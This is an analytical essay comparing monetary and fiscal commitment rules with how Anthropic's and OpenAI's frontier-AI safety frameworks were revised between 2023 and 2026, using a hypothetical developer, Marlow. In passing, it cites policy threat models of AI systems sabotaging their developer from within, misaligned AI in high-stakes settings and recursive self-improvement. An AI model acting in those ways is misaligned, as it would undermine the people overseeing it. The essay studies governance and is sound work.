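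American unemployment also fell faster than expected, partly because some people had stopped looking for work and so no longer counted as unemployed. The Bank of England had listed this as a weakness of the unemployment rate. The rate misled both central banks, but for partly different reasons. In Britain, by contrast, Carney reported that the share of people active in the labour market was at its highest for 25 years, and he took weak wages as a sign that there had been more slack than the Bank first thought.

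The Federal Reserve revised its promise twice before unemployment reached 6.5%. In December 2013, with unemployment at 7%, it said it would probably keep the rate near zero until well after unemployment fell below 6.5%, especially if inflation stayed low. In March 2014, with unemployment at 6.7%, it removed the threshold and said it would consider a wide range of information. Narayana Kocherlakota, a voting member, dissented because he thought the new wording weakened the credibility of the commitment to bring inflation back up to 2%. The Federal Reserve first raised the rate in December 2015, when unemployment was 5%.

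The first change is good evidence that this revision was also sensible, because it extended the promise, whereas Marlow would be tempted to shrink it. If a developer about to cross a threshold responded by adding safeguards, outsiders would have little reason to suspect its motives.

Both central banks had precise thresholds and ended up reinterpreting them, but nobody tampered with the figures. This goes against the prediction that precise numbers lead to edge testing. One reason for the lack of tampering is that neither bank compiled the unemployment statistics, so neither could have arranged for 7% to come out as 7.2%, whereas Marlow can choose the tests that produce Heron's score.

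### The Swiss franc floor

Investors fleeing the euro crisis pushed the Swiss franc almost to parity with the euro in August 2011. Less than two years earlier, a euro had bought about 1.50 francs, so Swiss exporters were in trouble. On 6 September the Swiss National Bank announced that it would no longer tolerate a rate below 1.20 francs per euro and would buy foreign currency in unlimited quantities to enforce that floor.

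The floor left very little room for interpretation, because the exchange rate was public and the bank had published no escape clause. But keeping the promise was expensive. The bank bought about 188 billion francs of foreign currency in 2012, and by the end of 2014 its foreign holdings had reached about 500 billion francs, roughly three-quarters of a year's Swiss output. By then the euro was falling against the dollar, and investors expected the European Central Bank to start buying government bonds on a large scale, which would weaken the euro further.

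On 12 January 2015 the Swiss bank's vice-chairman, Jean-Pierre Danthine, said publicly that the floor had to remain the cornerstone of its policy. Three days later the bank dropped it without warning. The franc briefly rose well past parity with the euro, and Swiss share prices fell by almost 9% that day.

The Swiss National Bank kept a very strict promise in full for 40 months, then openly abandoned it when the burden of keeping it looked likely to grow without limit. It did not evade the promise, or revise it in the way the Bank of England revised its own. The bank had a reasonable economic case, but it could not prepare anyone for the decision, because investors who knew that the floor was about to go would have bought as many francs as they could at the old price.

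As a result, investors could learn very little from the bank's reassurances at the end, because it would have said the same things whether it meant to keep the floor for another ten years or another three days. A developer in an expensive pause could likewise have a reason to sound committed until the day it gives up. But it would have a weaker excuse for surprising people. Nobody can make a fortune overnight by betting against a pause, so the developer could say weeks ahead that it was reconsidering.

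### The European Union's 3% deficit limit

The Maastricht Treaty of 1992 set reference limits of 3% of GDP for government deficits and 60% for government debt. If GDP grows by 5% a year in cash terms, a government with debt of 60% of GDP can borrow about 3% of GDP a year without increasing that ratio, since 5% of 60 is 3. The Stability and Growth Pact of 1997 added deadlines and possible fines for countries in the euro.

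Governments compiled their own accounts, and they began influencing how their deficits were measured before the euro existed. France needed a low deficit in 1997 to qualify for the new currency. That year the state took over the pension obligations of France Télécom, the national telephone company, in return for 37.5 billion francs, nearly half a percent of GDP. The payment counted as revenue at once, although the pensions would fall due over decades, and France reported a deficit of 3.0%. The EU's statistical office had approved the treatment, so France had followed the rules, but its finances had not lastingly improved by the full amount of the payment.

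In *What Do Deficits Tell Us about Debt?* (2006), Jürgen von Hagen and Guntram Wolff looked for this kind of behaviour across the EU. They used the fact that a deficit should show up as new debt. Suppose a government spends €3 billion more than it raises and also puts €2 billion into a loss-making railway. If it records the railway money as a share purchase, its official deficit is €3 billion, but its debt grows by €5 billion. Statisticians call the €2 billion difference a stock-flow adjustment.

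Such adjustments can be innocent. For example, a change in exchange rates can alter the value of a government's foreign debt. Von Hagen and Wolff therefore looked for a pattern across countries and years and found that the Pact had led governments to use these adjustments to hide deficits. The effect was especially strong for the part of the deficit caused by recessions, when cutting spending or raising taxes hurts most. This fits a model that Gian Maria Milesi-Ferretti published in 2003, in which the amount of creative accounting depends on how burdensome the rule is to obey and how much reputation the government stands to lose.

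Despite creative accounting, France and Germany both exceeded the 3% deficit limit in 2002 and were heading for about 4% in 2003. Germany had been the Pact's strongest advocate in the 1990s. The European Commission, the EU's executive, recommended that the finance ministers move both countries a step closer to fines. On 25 November 2003 the ministers declined and put the procedures on hold. Neither country could vote on its own case, but each could vote on the other's, and several of the remaining ministers had reason to think their countries might be next.

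The Commission took the ministers to the European Court of Justice. In July 2004 the court annulled their decision to put the procedures on hold, because they had gone outside the Pact's rules. But the court could not make them vote for the Commission's recommendations. Originally, a country could normally claim the Pact's exception for a severe downturn only if its economy had shrunk by at least 2% in a year. After the governments amended the Pact in 2005, any annual contraction could qualify, as could a long period of very slow growth.

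The accounting tricks were evasion, and the 2003 suspension came close to an open breach. The amendment is a mixed case. The governments had a good reason to change the Pact, since economists had long complained that it forced spending cuts in recessions, and the Commission's own president had called it stupid in 2002. But they changed it only after the two largest economies in the euro area had broken it.

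Of these public cases, the 3% deficit limit most resembles an AI developer's situation. The governments had a strong interest in the result, measured their own deficits and had a say in what happened when one of them failed. They used edge testing for as long as it worked, then turned to reinterpretation. The limit's precision made the evasion much easier to detect but did not prevent it, because the ministers still controlled the consequence. Von Hagen and Wolff could compare the reported deficits with debt figures, but someone who doubts a developer's ruling may have no second measurement to compare it with.

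### Banks just below a size threshold

Private firms respond to legal thresholds in much the same way. The Dodd–Frank Act, the American banking law of 2010, imposed extra requirements on banks with at least $10 billion in assets and further ones at $50 billion. At $10 billion a bank faced federal consumer supervision, stress tests and a cap on the fees it could charge shops for debit-card payments. The fee cap depended on the bank's size at the end of the calendar year, so banks also knew when they had to be below $10 billion to avoid it.

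Adrien Alvero, Sakai Ando and Kairong Xiao (2023), in *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say*, used the pile-up of banks just below regulatory size thresholds to estimate what regulation costs. They assume that, without thresholds, the number of banks should change smoothly with size. If banks hold back their growth to avoid the rules, too many will be just below a threshold and too few just above it. The more expensive the rules are, the more growth a bank will give up to avoid them.

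As a simplified example with invented figures, suppose banks earn 1% a year on their assets and crossing $10 billion costs $8 million a year. A bank that would otherwise grow to $10.5 billion would earn an extra $5 million, less than the cost, so it stops just short of $10 billion. A bank that would otherwise reach $12 billion would earn an extra $20 million, so it crosses. The break-even size is $10.8 billion. A researcher who found no banks between $10 billion and $10.8 billion could infer the annual cost as 1% of $0.8 billion, or $8 million.

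Alvero, Ando and Xiao modeled this choice using data on American banks. They estimated that the regulatory costs were substantial but well below the banks' own estimates. This matters for AI because developers also have an interest in exaggerating what a safeguard or a pause would cost them, and how much growth a firm will give up to avoid a rule is better evidence of that cost than its complaints.

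This is edge testing by profit-seeking firms. The method can detect it only because there are many banks, and it can't prove that any particular bank did it. One bank with $9.9 billion may simply have run out of good borrowers. If Marlow stops training at 3.8 times the earlier model's Effective Compute, the same comparison isn't possible, because there are only a few frontier developers and each writes its own thresholds.

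Banks also could not reinterpret the $10 billion threshold, because Congress had written it into law. They could ask Congress to change the law, and in 2018 it raised the $50 billion threshold to $250 billion for most purposes. Silicon Valley Bank, whose chief executive had lobbied for a higher threshold, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022 and failed the following March. People still disagree about whether the older rules would have saved it. A developer with a voluntary framework can amend its own text without lobbying anyone, so it has less reason than a bank to stay just under a threshold. Finding few models just under a threshold would therefore be weak evidence that developers are keeping their promises.

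### An escape clause that worked

Under the classical gold standard, which operated in its full international form from about 1880 to 1914, a government promised to exchange its currency for a fixed weight of gold. Governments repeatedly broke that promise, yet investors kept believing it. Michael Bordo and Finn Kydland (1995) argued in *The Gold Standard as a Rule* that this was possible because everyone understood the promise to include an escape clause. A country could stop exchanging notes for gold in a major emergency, such as a war, as long as it later resumed at the old price.

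Britain suspended payments in gold in 1797, during its wars with France, and resumed them in 1821 at the old rate. The United States did the same from 1862 to 1879 because of its civil war. Both countries went through years of falling prices before resuming, which hurt debtors. In Bordo and Kydland's account, investors who expected a return to gold were willing to lend to a government during the emergency, when it most needed the money. A country that never went back, or went back at a lower value, would lose that advantage in the next emergency.

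In Britain, an Act of 1844 limited how many banknotes the Bank of England could issue without gold behind them. In the panics of 1847, 1857 and 1866, the government wrote to the Bank promising to protect it if it broke the limit, on condition that it charged a high interest rate on its loans (8% in 1847 and 10% in 1857 and 1866). In 1847 and 1866, the letter calmed people enough that the Bank did not need to exceed the limit. The high rate gave the Bank's customers a reason to stop borrowing once the panic had passed.

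The exception was part of the promise, so these suspensions neither evaded nor revised it. This exception was hard to abuse because outsiders could see that there was a war or a panic, and they knew what the government had to do afterwards. In the panics, the government also decided whether the Bank could break the limit, so the Bank could not excuse itself.

The history of the gold standard does not prove that an escape clause will always preserve trust. Bordo and Kydland subtitled their paper "An Essay in Exploration", and the governments they studied had other reasons to return to gold, including the influence of wealthy creditors when most workers could not vote. After the First World War, Britain returned to the old rate again in 1925, but it was forced off gold for good in 1931. By then far more people could vote, and governments found unemployment much harder to ignore.

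The competitor clause in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy let Anthropic judge for itself whether a rival had passed a threshold without equivalent protections, possibly on evidence that nobody outside the industry could check. The clause also gave no terms for restoring the stricter safeguards once Anthropic had lowered them.

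## How Anthropic's policy has changed from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has amended its policy eight times since September 2023, and the latest known version is 3.4, from July 2026. It usually explains each change in its public log. In version 1.0, Anthropic described the policy as a framework that would "evolve over time", so an amendment is not in itself a breach.

| Version | Loosened | Tightened | Clarified, or mixed in effect |
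|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | Replication threshold becomes a checkpoint; test interval goes from three to six months; sixfold buffer goes | New threshold for automated research; Anthropic must argue that a model is far enough below each threshold | "ASL" now refers to safeguards, not models |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | Promise to define the next level in advance goes | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes | Automated-research threshold splits in two |
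| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | | |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | Unilateral pause commitment goes | Regular Risk Reports, with external review of some | |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | | | "Doubling" means the pace of progress; Anthropic may still pause voluntarily |
| 3.2 (April 2026) | | Anthropic's trust can demand external reviews and must approve the reviewers | |
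| 3.3 (May 2026) | | | New wording for the novel-weapons threshold |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | AI that only keeps progress steady does not meet the automated-research threshold; fewer staff must receive unredacted reports | Anthropic must disclose that it has made redactions | Several reviewers can share one report |

In 2024 and 2025, Anthropic added thresholds and relaxed other rules. From version 3.0 onwards, nearly all the rules it tightened cover what it must document and who can check it. The largest rule it loosened was a limit on what it could do with a model.

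### The first rewrite and four admitted lapses

Version 1.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* required the ASL-3 safeguards for any model capable of autonomous replication, meaning it could copy itself onto other computers, obtain resources and keep running without human help. In version 2.0, Anthropic turned this threshold into a checkpoint, which leads to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but doesn't require the safeguards themselves. Anthropic explained in the changelog, reprinted in version 3.4 (2026), that it no longer thought these abilities called for ASL-3 at the levels it had first considered.

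By version 2.2, the checkpoint was the ability to do a wide range of software engineering tasks that take two to eight hours. Anthropic said only that it would "aim to have met (or be close to meeting)" the ASL-3 security standard by the time a model reached it. The change may not have mattered much in practice, because Anthropic activated ASL-3 for other reasons in May 2025, about seven months after the change took effect. The four thresholds in version 3.4 include neither replication nor the checkpoint.

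Anthropic later dropped the sixfold buffer in version 1.0 of its policy. That version required tests after every fourfold rise in Effective Compute, and the tests had to trigger a warning while a model was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. Because the buffer was larger than the testing interval, a model that passed one test would be tested again before it became dangerous. For example, if the dangerous level is 60 units of Effective Compute, the warning comes at 10. A model at 9 units passes, and its next test comes at 36. If the warning comes only at 50, a model at 49 passes and the next compute-based test isn't due until 196.

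In version 2.0, Anthropic kept the fourfold interval but replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates of how much a model might improve. It called the buffer an aspirational goal and said the science of evaluation was too immature to show how large it should be. That is probably true, but uncertainty about the right size of a safety margin is usually a reason for a larger one. Anthropic also dropped a rule that set aside 1% of compute for elicitation, and instead required its testers to match a realistic adversary's effort.

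On the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic admitted four lapses in its first year under the policy. Two were the late evaluations and the missing elicitation techniques. Anthropic had also replaced some of the policy's autonomy tests without amending the policy, although on one reading of an ambiguous passage an amendment was required. In one domain, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold buffer.

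In three of the four cases, Anthropic then relaxed or removed the rule it had failed to meet. It doubled the testing interval, dropped the buffer, and stopped naming its tests in advance. In the fourth case, elicitation, it promised to do better by tracking the gaps systematically. It judged that all the lapses had posed minimal risk, and one of the two lessons it drew was that its policies needed more flexibility.

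Anthropic deserves credit for disclosing the three-day delay, which outsiders would have struggled to discover. There is also a decent argument for each change. But if a company loosens each rule after failing to meet it, its policy will end up describing whatever the company already does.

Anthropic also widened its escape clause. The 2023 text allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state scaling up AI so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent, and only in consultation with governments. By version 2.2 this had become the competitor clause, which any rival developer could trigger. Anthropic did not list this among the notable changes in its log entries for versions 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2.

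### Two revisions before the first ASL-3 launch

The original policy committed Anthropic to defining its tests for each safety level before it built models at the level below, so it would have had to define tests for ASL-4 before it had any ASL-3 models. Version 2.1, from 31 March 2025, dropped this commitment because dangerous abilities do not develop in distinct levels. Anthropic promised instead to reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. It still had to specify the safeguards for each threshold before it trained or deployed a model that reached that threshold.

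The reason has merit, since a model might become dangerous in biology long before it can do research on its own, and a single series of levels handles that badly. But the old promise required Anthropic to decide what it would do next while the question was still hypothetical, and the new one allowed it to wait. Anthropic launched its first model under ASL-3 safeguards 52 days after the change, without having specified ASL-4. In version 2.2, it said it planned to add the ASL-4 details in a future update. In the next update, version 3.0, it stopped listing controls for future levels.

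Version 2.2 changed a footnote about which insiders the ASL-3 security standard excludes. The standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", such as a highly skilled engineer working for a foreign intelligence service. The new footnote excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Marlow could now meet the standard even if it couldn't stop an engineer with wide access to its systems from stealing Heron.

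Anthropic gave two reasons. First, the weapons threat it feared involved large numbers of people using a model without its safeguards, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the safeguards on almost any question) than through theft. Few employees could steal a model anyway. Second, the danger from automated research came mostly from AI systems sabotaging the company from within, which doesn't depend on theft.

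The first argument is incomplete because having few potential thieves makes theft less likely but doesn't limit the damage. If a thief steals the weights even once and publishes them, everyone can use the model without its protections. Anthropic may have judged the chance of this low enough, but it published no estimate.

### Version 3.0 and the end of the unilateral pause

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Versions 2.1 and 2.2 repeated the sentence. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, replaced that commitment with the current split between Anthropic's own plans and its recommendations for the industry.

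For example, version 2.2 required at least ASL-4 security, which would protect the weights against state-level attackers, for a model that could dramatically accelerate AI progress. Version 3.4 lists a comparable level of protection as a recommendation for the industry, while Anthropic's own plan is to complete ambitious research projects on security.

The company argued that the total risk depends on every developer, and that if a careful one stops while others carry on, the least careful will set the pace and the careful one will lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Fudenberg and Koh's racing firms face the same difficulty when one of them cannot lower the risk by slowing down. However, Anthropic said in the introduction to the new policy that this situation "has not yet arisen". The competitor clause already covered a reckless rival, so Anthropic could have kept its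 pause commitment and invoked the clause if needed.

Its other argument, that the higher levels might be impossible without collective action, is stronger. Anthropic had managed ASL-3 alone and at reasonable cost, but it cited a finding by the research organisation RAND that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. Governments had moved slowly, and because the test results were ambiguous, Anthropic had a weak case for asking others to act. A promise to pause until it had that level of security could have meant pausing indefinitely.

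Barro and Gordon's case for looser but believable rules partly supports Anthropic, but the best rule in their model is still the strictest one that the central bank will keep. Anthropic could have promised to pause for up to three months, for example, or while it asked the government for help. In its announcement, it discussed only one alternative, which was to define the higher levels so that they were easy to meet. It rejected this as contrary to the spirit of the policy.

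In Appendix A, Anthropic promised to delay in two cases: when it has a clear lead, and when every close rival can show that it is being careful. Suppose Heron can automate most of Marlow's research, Marlow has copied the appendix, and two rivals are close. If only one of those rivals can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, Marlow has not promised to delay. It only has to make a "significant effort" to copy any much better safety measure that a competitor has adopted and that Marlow could adopt just as cheaply.

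So Anthropic does not promise in the appendix to pause in a close race with a careless rival, which is the case its collective-action argument is about. The other cases may be rare. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that leading American developers are often only a few months apart, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*. With gaps that small, Anthropic will seldom have "clear evidence" that nobody else will soon catch up. It also warned in the appendix that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

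A conditional promise can still do some good. In Fudenberg and Koh's middle range of risk, where the outcome depends on expectations, a published promise to match a careful rival could help each firm expect restraint from the other. But this only works if the rival can show that it is careful and Anthropic believes it.

The new policy does make it harder for Anthropic to justify going ahead with a model because competitors already pose the same risk. If that is the main reason, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve the Risk Report. The report must also compare Anthropic's models and safeguards with those of its rivals and explain how the comparison affected the decision. The old competitor clause required less, but it was an exception to a promise to stop, and the new policy drops most of that promise.

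Anthropic replaced some of the old requirements with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it grades itself on and does not treat as hard commitments. It has promised to try to avoid weakening a goal merely because it cannot meet it. Anthropic has met at least one goal early. In February 2026, it set a goal of finding more jailbreaks internally than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that Anthropic reached this goal on 6 October, almost three months ahead of its target date. This is real progress, although the company chose the goal, set the date and judged the result itself.

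Anthropic did not explain some of the changes since version 2.2 in either the announcement or the log. The weapons thresholds used to cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and now cover only chemical and biological ones. In version 1.0, Anthropic's examples of a catastrophe were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In version 3.4, they are existential threats and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A chemical attack that killed 3,000 people would clearly have counted as a catastrophe in 2023 but might not now.

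### The dispute over version 3.0

Critics of the change say that Anthropic broke its word, but defenders say that it never made a binding promise. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence by someone who worked on the policy, concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was committing itself irrevocably ("binding ourselves to the mast"), and its author expected some of them to be upset. But the author points out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

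People inside Anthropic had helped to create that impression. In October 2023 Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, argued in the essay *RSPs Are Pauses Done Right* that such policies offered a workable form of the pause that campaigners wanted. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, also interprets the early policy as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level.

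Both sides are right about the text, because Anthropic promised to pause and also kept the right to amend that promise. But its warning that it might change course concerned other developers passing a capability threshold without adequate safeguards, and in February 2026 Anthropic did not name any developer that had done so. It used its general power to amend the policy instead. Anyone who relied on the narrower warning, such as a researcher who joined the company because of the pause commitment, has a fair complaint.

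The argument continued into the autumn, when Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI regulation, listed version 3.0 among his complaints about Anthropic because it "abandons unilateral commitments to slow or stop". Amodei replied at length. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted the exchange, and his *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) summarises Amodei's defence of the new policy as a claim that the company needed flexibility.

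Amodei also argued that Anthropic had made expensive choices for safety. For example, it had its first Mythos-class models in February 2026 but did not make them generally available until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use in cyberattacks. None of the four thresholds in version 3.4 specifically covers cyberattacks, so the delay is evidence that Anthropic will hold back a model even when no threshold requires it to. Mowshowitz accepts that such decisions were expensive, but thinks that other considerations forced the company to make them in several cases.

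Even if Amodei is right about his own motives, good conduct does not fully replace a promise. Legislators deciding whether to delay a law, or rivals deciding whether to slow down, need to know what Anthropic will do next year under more pressure. A record of past restraint helps them guess, but a conditional promise would help more if they believed it.

Within six weeks, Anthropic responded to one criticism by stating more clearly in version 3.1 that it remained free to pause in cases the appendix does not cover. This added no obligation, since Anthropic could already pause in those cases, but it did prevent version 3.0 from being misread as forbidding such pauses. Anthropic later delayed pretraining its next model from November 2026 to January, which Mathur reports it did on its own initiative.

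### New definitions in 2026

The threshold for novel weapons has become narrower in some respects and broader in others. In version 2.2, a model met it if it could substantially help a state weapons programme with moderate resources and its own experts, either by designing a new weapon or by substantially speeding up existing work. Since version 3.3, the model has to be able to substitute for one of a few hundred world-leading specialists, from designing an agent to spreading it, and the weapon has to be capable of damage on the scale of COVID-19 or worse. A model that only saved an expert team a year of work would therefore no longer qualify.

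The team in the current definition has also changed and can now be any well-resourced group, not only a state. One example is a group with millions of dollars and some recent PhDs from top universities. A model that turned such a group into a serious threat would meet the threshold even if it was of little use to a government laboratory. Anthropic said it revised the wording in version 3.3 to match the threat better, but it didn't explain why it made this tradeoff.

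The automated-research threshold has changed more often. Version 3.0 described it as compressing two years of progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Version 3.1 clarified that this meant the pace of progress, and version 3.4 revised the definition. The pace must now be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest such rate it has seen over at least three generations of models. If progress on some index averaged 10 points a year from 2018 to 2024 but 14 over the fastest such period, the threshold would have risen from 20 points a year to at least 28.

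Version 3.4 also settled a harder case. Suppose progress would have slowed from 14 points a year to 7, but AI tools have kept it at 14, twice what it would have been. Anthropic decided that this does not meet the threshold, because the trend might continue. It wanted the threshold to mark the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems at an accelerating rate, and it admitted that this had been difficult to define.

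The reasoning is coherent, but half of the progress at a company in that position would come from AI. If the constraint on its pace were removed, perhaps because new data centres opened, progress could speed up sharply with little warning. Anthropic's separate threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings partly addresses this, because it covers heavy reliance on AI even if progress is steady.

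Other parts of the definition make it easier to meet. Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubling, and AI only has to plausibly account for much of it. The November 2026 declaration that Zinner reported depended on the word "expect". Anthropic could have waited longer under a definition limited to what it had already observed.

Anthropic listed both redefinitions in the introduction to its August *Risk Report* (2026). In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz remarks that the thresholds have gone from simple statements to more detailed ones. The new details still require judgement, though detail normally leaves less room for reinterpretation. Somebody has to estimate how fast AI would have progressed without help from AI, and no published statistic measures that.

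### The timing of the changes

Three of the revisions came shortly before important launches. Version 2.2 took effect 8 days before Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards. Version 3.3 came 14 days before the system card (the report on a model's testing) for Claude Mythos 5, and version 3.4 came 16 days before the launch of Claude Opus 5. This timing could lead critics to say that Anthropic adjusts its rules to suit the next model.

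Chance is enough to explain the timing of the two revisions in 2026. The Mythos 5 system card and Opus 5 came out 45 days apart. If Anthropic launched an important model every 45 days, 36% of dates would fall within the 16 days before a launch. Anthropic revised the policy five times that year, so we would expect about 1.8 revisions to fall in that window by chance, close to the two in the charge. Any further launches would raise the expected number.

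Chance is a less likely explanation for the timing of the earlier revisions, because launches were rarer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, the first model under ASL-3 safeguards, came out 87 days apart in 2025, so a random date between them had a 9% chance of falling in the last 8 days. Version 2.0 had also taken effect a week before Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If each of the three revisions in 2024 and 2025 had a 9% chance of coming so close to a launch, the probability that at least two would do so is about 2%. That figure somewhat overstates the case against chance, since anyone looking for coincidences can choose the window that makes them most striking.

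Model launches may prompt policy revisions. That could be innocent, because staff who apply a rule to a real model will notice faults that nobody saw in the abstract. But staff may also be revising rules that they notice the model is about to fail. The dates fit both explanations, so telling them apart requires examining what each revision changed.

By that measure, version 2.2 looks the worst. Anthropic narrowed the security standard just before declaring that it had met it, for reasons it could have given months earlier. It did say exactly which attackers it was excluding, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it would have passed under the old footnote. To dispel suspicion, it could have published an assessment against both versions.

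METR assessed Anthropic's models for automated research as they stood on 15 July, a week after the redefinition in version 3.4 took effect. That timing matters more than the launch of Opus 5, because the new wording governed the assessment. If Anthropic hoped the redefinition would keep the threshold out of reach, it gained little, because METR still thought it plausible that the July models had crossed it. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and read the "dramatic acceleration" threshold as already crossed. Four months after the revision, Anthropic itself declared that the threshold had been met.

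The revision with the largest effect, which isn't among the three in the charge, removed the lower of Anthropic's two automated-research thresholds, the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before version 3.0 took effect, Anthropic said that it was becoming increasingly difficult to rule out that its models had crossed this threshold. Crossing it would not have been very burdensome, because Anthropic already had the required security and had promised to write reports on sabotage risk for its most capable new models.

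If version 2.2 had still applied in November, a ruling that a model had crossed the higher threshold would have required Anthropic to protect against theft by state-level attackers or adopt interim measures that were just as good. If it had done neither, it would have had to restrict its models. Anthropic removed that requirement almost nine months before it declared the successor threshold met, so a search for revisions in the weeks before a launch would miss the change.

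## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers have changed their frameworks

OpenAI has replaced its framework only once since December 2023, while Anthropic has amended its own eight times. OpenAI made nearly all of its changes in April 2025, almost sixteen months before it said that a model called Astra might have reached its highest cybersecurity threshold. That gap makes it unlikely that OpenAI wrote its cybersecurity rules with Astra in mind. The timing is less reassuring for biology, where OpenAI's models were already approaching a lower threshold by June 2025, two months after the changes.

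### OpenAI's rules in 2023

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) called for rating models low, medium, high or critical in four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. OpenAI would rate each model with and without safeguards. It would release a model only if the rating with safeguards was medium or lower, and develop it further only if that rating was high or lower. It would repeat its tests whenever Effective Compute more than doubled, while Anthropic's testing interval was a fourfold increase.

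OpenAI included a hypothetical case that resembles what happened in 2026. In it, staff find a better prompting technique and forecast that a new model will reach a critical rating in cybersecurity within six months, once it finishes training. The chief executive agrees, and OpenAI stops training the model based on the forecast alone, until safeguards can keep its rating at high or below.

### High and Critical cyber capability

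Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the low and medium ratings. High now means that a model significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical means that it creates a new kind of threat "with no ready precedent". Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The cyber definitions refer to zero-day exploits, which attack flaws that a program's makers don't yet know about.

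| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| High | Can develop proofs of concept for high-value exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carry out a whole operation from a detailed strategy | Removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful vulnerabilities |
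| Critical | Can develop working zero-day exploits of every severity "across all software projects", or devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a high-level goal | Can develop such exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems", or devise and carry out the same novel attacks |
| Before releasing a High model | Safeguards must bring the rating down to medium | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
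| While developing a High model | Security must prevent theft of the model | Security controls must meet OpenAI's High standard |
| While developing a Critical model | Safeguards must bring the rating down to high | Safeguards must sufficiently minimise the risk, and development halts until OpenAI has specified a Critical standard |

The new wording tightened the rule by making Critical easier to reach. Read literally, the 2023 phrase "all software projects" excluded a model that failed against even one program. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) designated Astra as Critical because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws across "many well-protected systems". That finding alone would not have met the 2023 wording, although Astra might have qualified under the other criterion, novel attacks from a high-level goal.

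OpenAI has also explained High in words that do not appear in the framework. Its models' scores on capture-the-flag hacking challenges rose from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance*, which OpenAI published that December, said High meant models that could develop working zero-day remote exploits or meaningfully assist with complex, stealthy intrusions. In the framework, only the definition of Critical mentions zero-days. A model that automated attacks through known but unpatched flaws would fit the framework's definition of High better than it would fit the zero-day criterion in this explanation. The difference probably had little effect, because OpenAI said it would plan as though every new model could reach High, but an explanation like this can change a threshold without an amendment to the framework.

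### What else changed in April 2025

In 2023, OpenAI planned to judge its safeguards by rerunning the capability tests on the protected model. By 2025, it rightly considered this approach flawed, since refusals can hide a model's abilities from testers. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard directly and asks whether the remaining risk is small enough, but it doesn't say how small. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, finds the new version clearer than the old one but argues that it "isn't much of a commitment" because it says little about the level of assurance OpenAI needs.

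OpenAI's threshold for self-improvement became much harder to reach. In 2023, a model counted as critical if it could do AI research fully autonomously, for example by finding and validating a way to double computing efficiency. In 2025, OpenAI required either a superhuman research agent or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. It gave the example of going from its o1 model to o3 in four weeks. At that speed, about three new generations would arrive in the three months it might take to confirm that the speed-up was sustained. Anthropic set its own threshold at a doubling of the pace, so a sustained threefold speed-up could cross it without meeting OpenAI's fivefold measure.

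OpenAI's 2023 framework rated a model Critical in biology if it helped anyone at all make a known biological weapon. Since 2025, that capability has counted only as High. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from the framework and moved nuclear and radiological weapons and autonomous replication into a research category with weaker obligations. The change to replication came about six months after Anthropic had demoted its own replication threshold to a checkpoint.

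Some of the checks on OpenAI became optional. In 2023, it promised that qualified outsiders would audit its ratings. Under version 2, it uses outside evaluators if it decides that a model warrants deeper testing and they are available. It no longer has to test after every doubling of Effective Compute, and it tests a model during training only if its forecasts justify it. Testing during training matters for Critical models because their safeguards have to be ready before training ends. OpenAI also gave less priority to its safety drills, which it had planned to hold at least once a year, partly to test whether its procedures held up under business pressure.

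OpenAI tightened its framework in one respect. The 2023 limits on deployment applied to external release, but a model rated High for cyber capability now needs safeguards against its own misbehaviour before OpenAI can use it internally on a large scale.

OpenAI kept the same people in charge of its framework. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff, reviews the evidence and makes recommendations. The chief executive or someone he designates appoints its members, makes the final decision and can act without consulting the group, though the board can reverse the decision. Changes to the framework go through the same process.

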